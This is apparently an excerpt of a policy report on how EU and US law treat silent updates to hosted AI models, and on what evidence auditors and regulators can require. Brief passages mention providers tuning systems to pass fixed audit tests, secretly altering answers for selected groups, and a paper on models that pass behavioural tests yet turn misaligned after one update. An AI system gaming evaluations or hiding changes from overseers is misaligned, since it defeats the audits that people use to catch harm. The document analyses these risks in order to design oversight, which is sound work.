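The insurer could have tested its agent for bias every week and saved every request it made. As of December 2026, hardly any AI-specific law requires it to do either. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the most detailed rules, but the EU has postponed those that matter most to deployers. In the United States, the duties depend on the industry, and some of the documents companies follow most closely are non-binding guidance.

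### Which parts of the AI Act apply

The AI Act treats *general-purpose models*, such as GPT-6 Astra, separately from the AI systems that companies build on them. It places its strictest duties on *high-risk* systems, which include those used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. In July 2026 the European Union postponed most of the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates are now:

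| Duty or power | Articles | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and safety duties for general-purpose models | 53, 55 | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines | 91–93, 101 | 2 August 2026 |
| Logs and supply-chain duties for Annex III systems | 12, 19, 25, 26 | 2 December 2027 |
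| Incident reports and explanations of decisions | 73, 86 | Disputed, but probably 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |

High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

The dispute in the last row arises because Articles 73 and 86 are outside the part of the Act that the EU postponed. *Article 73*, on the website artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates. The central bank's reading is more convincing because both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define "high-risk".

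High-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recital in the original Act equates a significant design change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines by the change's effect. A provider's silent update could therefore end a deployer's exemption without the deployer noticing.

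### Whether the claims agent is high-risk

Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Its wording does not include home insurance or claims handling, so the high-risk rules would probably not apply to the agent that denied the water-damage claim, even after December 2027.

A public authority doing similar work would have stricter duties. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a system that flags suspicious applications for sickness benefits. The system counts as high-risk even though a person investigates each flagged case, because the flag can delay or prevent payment. Even the final version of the guidelines will not bind courts.

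To see what the postponed rules would do, suppose that in January 2028 the insurer launches a second agent, built on the same hosted model, to price health insurance. In March it quotes a customer a very high premium, and in October she complains. The insurer would be the agent's deployer. Because it built the agent and put it into service, it would also be the "provider" of the high-risk system under the Act. That role is called *system provider* here to distinguish it from the company behind the model.

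### Logs and the six-month minimum

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to automatically record events throughout its life. The logs must help people monitor the system and recognise risks and substantial modifications. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't expressly require a pricing agent's logs to include the full prompt, the model name in the response or the raw output.

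Articles 19 and 26 require the system provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. If the insurer kept logs for only six months, it could delete the log of a 15 March quote in mid-September, before the customer complains. It would struggle to defend that period if customers have longer to complain. Financial institutions must also keep these logs with the records that financial services law requires, and that law may set a longer period.

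The insurer could log only changes to its own prompt, filters and routing. These articles don't require the company behind the model to log its own changes, unless it is also the system provider.

### When a change becomes a substantial modification

A *conformity assessment* is the procedure for showing that a system meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 3 defines a *substantial modification* as a change made after launch that the system provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, which the system provider carries out itself for most Annex III systems.

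This definition can cover changes to a system prompt, filter or router, because it depends on the effect of the change, not on which component changed. Adding one sentence to a prompt could therefore count. If the original assessment had planned for new weights, introducing them might not count.

It is not yet settled how regulators will apply the definition to hosted models. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) discusses a recruitment tool whose accuracy changes noticeably when its vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version. Whether that change is substantial depends on what the original assessment anticipated. The paper proposes that official guidance classify typical changes, including new system prompts and filters. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines when the paper appeared in June.

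System providers therefore have a reason to write broad assessments. The insurer might plan in advance for any successor model that passes a fixed set of pricing tests, to avoid a new assessment at each switch. That would be reasonable if the tests were good, but a vague plan could allow almost any change.

Even a well-planned change to one AI system can impair another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to score patients' surgical risk and a second, which relies on those scores, to raise an alarm if patients deteriorate after surgery. When the first vendor recalibrates its scores under an approved plan, the alarm system may work less well, although nobody has changed it.

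The insurer can't assess the effect of a silent update because it doesn't know the update happened. It is also unclear who would have made the modification. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider under the Act. Read literally, this could make the model's developer responsible for the insurer's pricing agent. A regulator might hesitate to apply the rule this way, since the developer changed a model with many customers and may not know this agent exists.

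Article 25 also requires the system provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help needed for compliance. The July amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The insurer could use this duty to ask for notice of changes to prompts, filters and routing, but the article doesn't expressly list such notices.

### Investigating an incident

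Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the system provider to report a serious incident to the authorities, usually within 15 days of learning about it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One high insurance premium would not normally qualify, but systematic discrimination against an ethnic group might.

The system provider must then investigate. While doing so, it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For example, the insurer couldn't rewrite its prompt to see whether the discrimination disappeared and only then tell the authorities.

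This rule gives evidence only limited protection. It applies to the system provider's own investigation, and it no longer prevents an alteration once the authorities know it is planned. It doesn't require anyone to preserve the original system, and it doesn't stop the model's developer from making a routine update the next day. The Commission published draft guidance on incident reporting in September 2025, and Latvijas Banka still lists it as a draft.

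### Explaining a decision to the customer

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An insurer, for example, would have to tell a customer that a model set her premium and which facts counted against her. The article does not expressly require the insurer to tell her whether a filter or hidden prompt had changed.

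Data protection law already gives the home-insurance customer something similar. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company for meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that it makes solely by automated means and that significantly affect them. In a February 2025 case about a credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If the agent denied the water-damage claim without real human involvement, the insurer would have to give the customer that explanation. It could describe its own rules and the data it used, but not instructions that the provider kept hidden.

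### What model providers must document

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date, including how they trained and tested the model. They must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and make a shorter set of information available to companies that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses systemic risk. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

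The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Signatories agree to update their documentation for new versions of a model and to keep earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer within 14 days most requests for information from companies that build on the model.

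Providers may use the code to show how they comply, but the European Union noted in its July amendments that following a code creates no legal presumption of compliance.

Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules focus mainly on the model, while companies often change the prompts, filters and routing around it. The rules also rely on terms such as "material" change without clearly defining them. The code covers some of these changes. A signatory has to revise its safety report if a change seriously undermines its case that the model's systemic risks are acceptable. Removing a filter against biological weapons might undermine that case, but adding a sentence to a hidden prompt that made the model stricter about slow leaks almost certainly would not.

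### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand documents from model providers. If those aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or other technical means, and can request the source code. The Commission can require fixes, restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

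An evaluation through the API would test the model with whatever prompt, filters and routing the provider used that day. It would not show what the provider had used earlier, and the Act doesn't require providers to keep old versions running for such tests.

The July amendments gave the AI Office a further power over AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a provider's own chatbot. The Office can order the company to explain the system and keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. Such an order could preserve old prompts and routing rules if the company still had them. It would not normally cover the insurer's agent, because the insurer built that on another company's model.

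### Three American approaches to change

For 15 years, American banks followed a supervisory letter called SR 11-7 when they tested and monitored their models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The guidance advises banks to validate models before use, compare their output with real outcomes and keep monitoring them. This advice also covers models from vendors that don't reveal their code.

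A bank that followed this advice might notice when a vendor's credit-scoring model started making worse predictions, even if the vendor hadn't announced a change. But the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore doesn't cover a hosted language model's prompt, filter or router, although banks should still decide for themselves what controls such systems need. The guidance is also not binding. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

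**Medical devices.** The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a device in advance. The manufacturer may submit a *predetermined change control plan*, in which it describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need one. A statute provides for these plans, but the FDA's guidance on how to write them is not binding.

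A silent update to a hosted model fits this approach badly, because the manufacturer can't test a change before release if it doesn't know about it. American quality rules for devices, which have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, address part of the problem. Where applicable, they require a written agreement that the supplier will notify the manufacturer before making changes that affect whether the purchased product meets the agreed requirements. Such changes could include a new prompt, filter or router as well as new weights. A manufacturer that can't get this agreement has a good reason not to build a diagnostic device on that API.

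**Hiring tools.** New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

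Suppose the audit finds that a tool advances 40% of men and 36% of women, a ratio of 0.90. Two months later the model's provider changes a hidden prompt, and the rate for women falls to 24% and the ratio to 0.60. The employer could still rely on the audit for about ten more months, because the law doesn't expressly require a new one after a change. It doesn't set a minimum ratio either, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

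The city's rules also generally call for historical data from the tool's actual use. If the provider changed the model while the data were being collected, the audit may combine results from several versions of the system without accurately describing any of them. Facchini argues that changes to the model should trigger new audits, but that would work only if employers learned of the changes.

### Lenders' reasons for denial

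Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that rejects a completed application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days. It must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. "Income insufficient for the amount requested" could be an acceptable reason, but "your score was too low" would not be. The reasons must also be the ones that led to the denial.

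This binding duty applies no matter which component changed. A lender can't excuse an inaccurate reason by blaming the provider's new filter. It also can't safely copy the reason a language model wrote, because that may not be what caused the model's answer.

Regulation B usually requires American lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, along with the information they used to evaluate them and the reasons they stated for their decisions. It doesn't specifically require them to record a prompt or model version, but a prompt containing the applicant's finances would probably count as information used in the evaluation. If the water-damage claim had been an American loan application, the lender would still have to have the March file in October.

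### Deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A provider might break this law by promising a fixed model and secretly replacing it, or by advertising a safety filter after switching it off. But the law doesn't generally require companies to announce every update or keep old versions. A silent change is harder to challenge if the provider reserves the right to change its prompts and routing and makes no contrary promise.

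The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces this law, can compel companies it investigates to produce documents. It could obtain a provider's old prompts and routing rules only if the provider still had them. The FTC's authority over insurers is limited where states regulate them, so this law would be more useful against an American model provider than against an insurer.

### What the insurer and the provider would have to produce

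If the insurer in the water-damage case is in the EU, these are the duties that would apply in December 2026, leaving aside national insurance law and the companies' own contracts:

| Evidence | Insurer | Model provider |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's personal data in the claim file | Must give her a copy on request if it still holds the data | Must help the insurer respond if it processes the data on the insurer's behalf |
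| An explanation of the denial | Must provide one on request if the decision was solely automated | No direct duty to the customer |
| Documentation of the model | No duty to create it | Must keep it current, with the exceptions for older and open-source models |
| A log of every request the agent made | No AI Act duty | No AI Act duty |
| March's hidden prompt, filter rules and routing | Has no access to them | No general duty to keep them for this claim |
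| A working copy of March's system | No duty | No duty |

National insurance law may require the insurer to keep the claim file and justify the denial, and a court may order either company to hand over evidence it still has. The EU's new product liability rules would help with disclosure only if the customer had suffered a kind of harm the rules cover. For the pricing agent in 2028, the main difference in the table would be that the insurer would have to keep the log for at least six months, while the last two rows would stay the same.

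The customer could also take her complaint about her Polish name to a public body that enforces equality law. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, such a body can obtain documents that companies keep under the Act by asking the authority that supervises the AI system. An insurer whose home-insurance agent falls outside the high-risk rules may have no such documents.

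## What auditors and regulators can realistically require

No general rule makes the provider keep March's hidden prompt, filter rules or routing, but a regulator could write one. Some of the evidence would cost a provider very little to keep, but some of it nobody could supply at any price. The table compares eight possible requirements:

| Requirement | Feasible now? | Cost | Who holds the evidence | How a company could evade it | Verdict |
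|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier for the whole served system in every response | Yes | Low | Provider issues it, deployer saves it | Leave a component out | Require |
| Dated public change log | Yes | Low | Provider, with outside copies | Write vague entries or skip some | Require |
| Notice, with a period when both versions run | Yes, except for urgent fixes | Moderate | Provider | Keep calling a model a "preview" | Require for planned replacements |
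| Deployer records, and tests before a switch | Yes | Low for records, moderate for tests | Deployer | Choose easy tests | Require for decisions about people |
| New audit after a change | Yes, if a quick check comes first | High | Auditor and deployer | Tune the system to the audit | Require in two stages |
| Old snapshots that investigators can use | Weights yes, whole system only roughly | Moderate to high | Provider | Restore a different system | Require for high-stakes uses |
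| Deterministic serving | Partly | Moderate to high | Provider and deployer | Show repeatability only on a quiet server | Offer as an option |
| Exact reproduction of every past output | No | Prohibitive | Nobody has all of it | Return a saved copy | Don't require |

### An identifier for the whole served system

API responses already include a model name, so a provider could add a code that identifies its prompt, filters and the rest of the system. OpenAI's system fingerprint partly did this. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 fingerprints from six OpenAI model names in spring 2026, using the same prompt and account throughout. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes in two months. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the code covers, so a customer who sees a new one can't tell whether a filter or the chips changed. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of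 its newer Responses API.

Separate codes for the weights, hidden prompt, filters, routing rules and serving software would be more useful than one code for everything. The insurer could then ignore most software updates but investigate a new filter. The prompt's code should also leave out text that changes by design, such as today's date, which would change a hash of the full prompt every day.

The codes have to describe the configuration that handled each request, because a version number for the whole service wouldn't reveal changes that affect only some users. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, written after the dispute over Claude Fable 5's hidden limits, warns that a company could secretly alter answers for one demographic group, political party or person.

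Trade secrecy is a reason for providers not to publish their prompts and filter rules, but a weak reason not to identify them by a hash, which doesn't contain the text. Someone who correctly guessed a short prompt could confirm the guess by hashing it, but the provider can prevent this by adding a long secret random number to the text before hashing.

The codes would add perhaps a few hundred characters to each response. Most of the work would be in keeping an internal register of configurations, which a provider also needs to investigate its own faults. A dishonest provider could still issue false codes. Secure hardware could make that harder, but Ristea and Mavroudis note that the key-management system this requires doesn't yet exist for AI services. Until it does, outside monitoring can at least find cases where the answers shift but no code changes. A regulator can also punish a false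 code more easily than a failure to disclose a change, because the code is a specific false statement.

### A complete log without the secrets

Eight of the nine providers in the Scorecard already publish a changelog, though only two flag safety-relevant changes. A provider could add an entry whenever one of its codes changes, giving the exact time, the affected models and the expected effect. The insurer could then look up the March codes and read every entry between then and October. Because providers can edit their own pages, outsiders should keep copies.

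Vague entries are probably a bigger danger than false ones. A regulator can easily check whether an entry includes a time and a component, but would struggle to disprove "improved response quality". Chauvin asks providers to disclose every change to models or infrastructure, however small, so that users can check their own applications. He also asks them to offer log-probabilities where these wouldn't help anyone steal a model. Outsiders could then detect many of the changes missing from a log for a few cents a year.

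A detailed change log could help people get around safeguards. If a provider announced that its weapons filter no longer covered a certain language, attackers would soon try that language. But the log can record when the filter changed without describing how. Attackers would still learn when to try again, but they can already find that out by resending old prompts. The risk justifies withholding the details, or delaying them until the provider has fixed the weakness, but not hiding the date of the change.

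The withheld details could go to a regulator in confidence. The EU's *Model Documentation Form* already divides information this way, marking each item for the AI Office, national authorities or the companies that build on the model. The authorities must state their legal basis and purpose when they request information. According to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect what signatories send to the AI Office under the code's safety chapter.

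Suppose the public log showed that the provider changed its hidden prompt in June. The regulator could read both versions and tell the ombudsman whether the change had anything to do with leaks, without passing on the text. This would take longer than publishing the text, and the regulator would need staff who understand prompts and filters. Reading might not be enough, since Anthropic tested its own word limit for weeks without noticing the harm, so the regulator would sometimes have to run both versions.

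Forethought suggests that a company could, without a regulator's involvement, publish a "system spec" describing how its whole system should behave and promise not to secretly degrade or alter answers to selected requests. Employees who saw a violation could then cite a clear promise when reporting it. Forethought concedes that such pledges give fairly weak protection and wants outside verification to follow.

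### Three triggers for disclosure

A provider can keep a complete log without alerting every customer to every entry. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine cases in which even expert users can't explain why a new version answers the same input differently. They argue that disclosing every update would make this worse, because people would have too much to read. A doctor in an emergency, for example, may have no time to read the update documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley would notify each group of users only when a change passes a threshold that matters for their work. A claims handler might need to know that the agent now denies more claims for slow leaks, but not that the provider has a new tokenizer.

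Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change":

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation and possibly reconsider the model's legal classification |
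| Drift | A shift beyond a calibrated threshold in the answers to a large set of prompts, such as more answers in the wrong format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

They call their numerical thresholds illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the limits. The component trigger is the easiest to enforce because it needs no measurement. A provider knows when it has edited a prompt and can't avoid disclosure by arguing that the effect was small. The listed components don't expressly include serving software, but a regulator should add it because Anthropic's 2025 token-selection bug arose there.

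Thresholds for the other two triggers have to allow for ordinary randomness. A limit like the 99% agreement that Zhu and Zhang required would raise an alarm at every test. They estimate that a pilot of roughly 1,000 calls, about 2% of their study's total, would have revealed the problem in advance.

A threshold can also be so low that it filters out very little. In *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, analysed 143 updates from five developers and judged that 61.1% could increase systemic risk, while 4.8% focused on improving safety. The paper recommends a comprehensive risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms, and gives the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones as an example. Putting an existing model on a phone seems less urgent to assess than changing how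 it handles medical questions. If most updates need a comprehensive assessment, assessors will have little time for the ones that matter most.

Providers can optimise for any fixed test. If a regulator published 500 prompts for measuring drift, a provider could keep those answers steady while the rest of the model's behaviour changed. Engineers who have to pass a test before release naturally fix the faults it finds, so this can happen without bad faith. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders secret ones, but they expect this only to reduce the problem.

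Ristea and Mavroudis would use both public and private test prompts. Anyone could rerun the public prompts, while the tester would keep a second set private and replace it regularly. If the private results changed and the public ones stayed the same, the provider might have adapted to the public test. The tester would have to vary accounts, locations and patterns of use to look like ordinary customers, or the provider could recognise the private prompts too.

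### Notice, overlap and urgent fixes

When a provider plans to replace a model, the deployer needs a period in which it can call both versions. The insurer can then send the same saved claims to each and compare the denial rates. If the provider withdraws the old model on the day it releases the new one, the insurer can't make that comparison, even with six months' notice.

Running two versions takes extra chips, so the overlap can't last indefinitely. The insurer could finish a few hundred test runs in a day, but might need weeks to investigate the results and rewrite its prompt. Three months seems a reasonable minimum for an insurer, but a medical device that needs a new regulatory review may need much longer.

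A notice duty must also define clearly which models it covers. In the documents that Facchini analysed, OpenAI's six-month minimum notice falls to about two weeks for previews, and Together AI promises as little as three days' notice before it redirects requests to another model. A provider could avoid most of a notice duty by leaving a popular model in preview, so the duty should depend on how customers use the model, not on the provider's label. It should also be in the contract or the law, not just the documentation.

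Providers can't delay urgent security fixes to meet these requirements. If someone discovers a prompt that makes a model reveal other customers' files, the provider should block it at once and not keep the vulnerable system running for comparison. The new code can appear in responses immediately, and the provider can add a dated log entry the same day and publish an explanation once it's safe. The provider should have to give a reason for using this exception, which OpenAI did not do when it shortened the notice for gpt-4.1.

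### Tests before a deployer switches

The deployer holds its own records, so a regulator can require them without the provider's cooperation. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) recommends that developers specify a fixed model version, record it with the other details of each run, and update it only through change control, the review process companies use for other software changes. Camuffo and colleagues advise retesting the model on a fixed set of items with known answers whenever the provider, version or settings change. If reliability falls materially, the user should pause or go back to the old version.

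Chishti and colleagues turn this advice into a procedure. A *production contract* sets out what the model must do in a particular application. A test suite groups prompts by the kind of harm a failure could cause, and the deployer runs each prompt several times. A *compatibility gate* then compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the switch pending review if any group falls short.

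Their example is an assistant that writes database code. It has to pass more than 95% of the functional tests, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. The insurer might set separate limits for wrongly denied claims, unreadable verdicts and verdicts that change with the customer's name, so that a better average couldn't compensate for a large rise in wrongful denials.

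Chishti and colleagues tried the method with 25 prompts on seven Claude models. The models' database and login code was fairly stable, but their answers to tasks with a strict output format changed more. Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its answers to another task in extra data. An overall score could have hidden these failures. The researchers generated the answers by hand through Anthropic's website and chose their limits by intuition, so the trial doesn't show that the gates work in practice.

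A strict limit can be less strict than it sounds. Suppose a deployer runs 25 prompts five times each and accepts a model only if all 125 answers have the right format. A model that breaks the format in 1% of answers would still pass 28% of the time:

0.99¹²⁵ ≈ 0.28

A larger test would catch it more reliably but cost more.

The gate also can't stop a silent update, because the new system is already answering customers when the insurer first tests it. By then the insurer can only change its prompt, use another model or send claims to its staff. It therefore needs to repeat the tests regularly, even when it hasn't planned a switch, and have a fallback ready.

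An insurer could make its own gate meaningless by testing only simple claims. An auditor should be able to see the test set and add cases to it, for example from complaints that customers won.

### When to repeat an audit

Facchini recommends a new audit whenever a deployer learns of a retirement, a redirect or a changed fingerprint. The first two are sensible triggers, but fingerprints like OpenAI's change far too often. One pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different fingerprints in two months, and repeating Facchini's 5,400-call test for each would take 880,200 calls.

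A two-stage rule would be more practical. After any change to the prompt, filters, routing or serving software, the deployer would run a quick check on saved cases. It would commission a full audit if the check found a meaningful difference or whenever the weights changed. The deployer should also schedule some full audits at random, because a quick check can miss a small change in bias.

The size of an update is a poor guide to its effects. The ICML paper *Hair-Trigger Alignment* shows that a language model can pass all standard tests of its behaviour and still become severely misaligned after one harmless-looking update. The paper proves that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary updates often have this effect. The possibility is still a good reason to test the system's behaviour after an update, even one the provider calls minor.

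Auditors could also make their reports easier to recheck. A position paper for ICML 2026, *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, asks the conference to require a *drift-audit artifact* with papers whose main claims rely on hosted models. It would contain three things:

- a few tests of behaviour that should stay constant, such as the answer format, tool calls or refusals
- a machine-readable record of the model and how the researchers used it
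- a script that runs the tests again

If other researchers can't reproduce a result, they can run the script to see whether the service has changed. The paper predicts that this would make replication more stable and help them find the cause of a failure faster, and both predictions can be tested.

The insurer's auditor could have attached a similar package to the January report. The ombudsman might then have learned within an hour that the agent's behavior had changed since January. A pass would be weaker evidence than a failure, because an agent can keep the same answer format while it starts treating Polish names differently. For a fairness audit, the package would need matched claims under different names, and enough of them to detect a gap large enough to matter.

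### Permission to test

Auditors may not be free to run these tests. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read as restricting it. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", although it had the second-highest total on the Scorecard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports.

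An insurer that tests its own claims agent isn't building a rival model, so the five broader rules probably don't prohibit the testing. A researcher who publishes a comparison of several providers has more reason to worry, especially if their employer also develops models. Even a small risk of losing access can deter someone whose work depends on it.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set time. Similar protections exist in copyright law and financial regulation, and for whistleblowers.

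A ban on commercial aims could exclude the audit firms that companies pay to check their systems, so that condition should depend on the test's purpose, not on whether someone pays for it. Any required notice to the provider should come after the test, so that the provider can't single out the auditor's requests.

### Old snapshots for investigators

Keeping a model's weights is affordable. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, and the prompts, filter rules and routing settings need much less. Anthropic has already promised to preserve the weights of its public models. But running an old model is expensive because it can occupy many chips that the provider would otherwise use for current customers.

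A regulator could therefore require providers to store old systems and restore them on request, without having to keep them online. A court, a regulator or an accredited investigator could ask for the March system, and the provider would have a few weeks to restore it. The investigator could then send it the recorded claim several hundred times. Restoring a system for every burst-pipe claim wouldn't be worthwhile, but one restored system could help settle hundreds of similar complaints.

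The provider holds all this evidence and could restore a different system from the one it served. An investigator with access to the provider's machines could check for this by recalculating the hashes of the restored weights and prompt and comparing them with the codes in the insurer's March records. The investigator should work on an isolated network, since old software may have known security flaws and old filters may be easier to evade.

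If the original chips were gone, the restored system would still be an approximation, but that is enough for most disputes. If the restored model denies the claim in 95% of runs, small rounding differences are unlikely to explain the denial. The retention period, like the insurer's own, should last at least as long as the period in which customers can complain.

### Deterministic answers and exact reproduction

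An investigator could check the denial letter word for word if the system had been retained and had served its answers deterministically. Newer methods have made deterministic serving less expensive, but mostly on models smaller than those behind the leading commercial services. Providers could reasonably offer a deterministic mode at a higher price, and a regulator could reasonably require it in the few fields where an exact check is worth the money.

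The regulator would have to test the mode on a busy server, where the software Zhu and Zhang tried did much worse than on a quiet one. A deployer should also have to estimate how close each important decision was to going the other way, for example by rewording the prompt, because a repeatable answer doesn't show this.

Requiring exact reproduction of every past output would be much more demanding. Every provider would have to serve all its traffic deterministically and preserve every configuration, along with working chips of the right kind. Deployers would have to keep every input, including personal data that the law may require them to delete, and the contents of every database their agents consulted. These measures still would not make it possible to reproduce answers already served nondeterministically, because nobody recorded how the server grouped the requests at each step.

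A company could also appear to comply by saving each answer and returning the saved copy on request. An investigator who didn't watch the computation couldn't tell that copy from a newly generated answer. The ombudsman can ask for the saved copy directly, and the insurer can provide it without restoring the March system.
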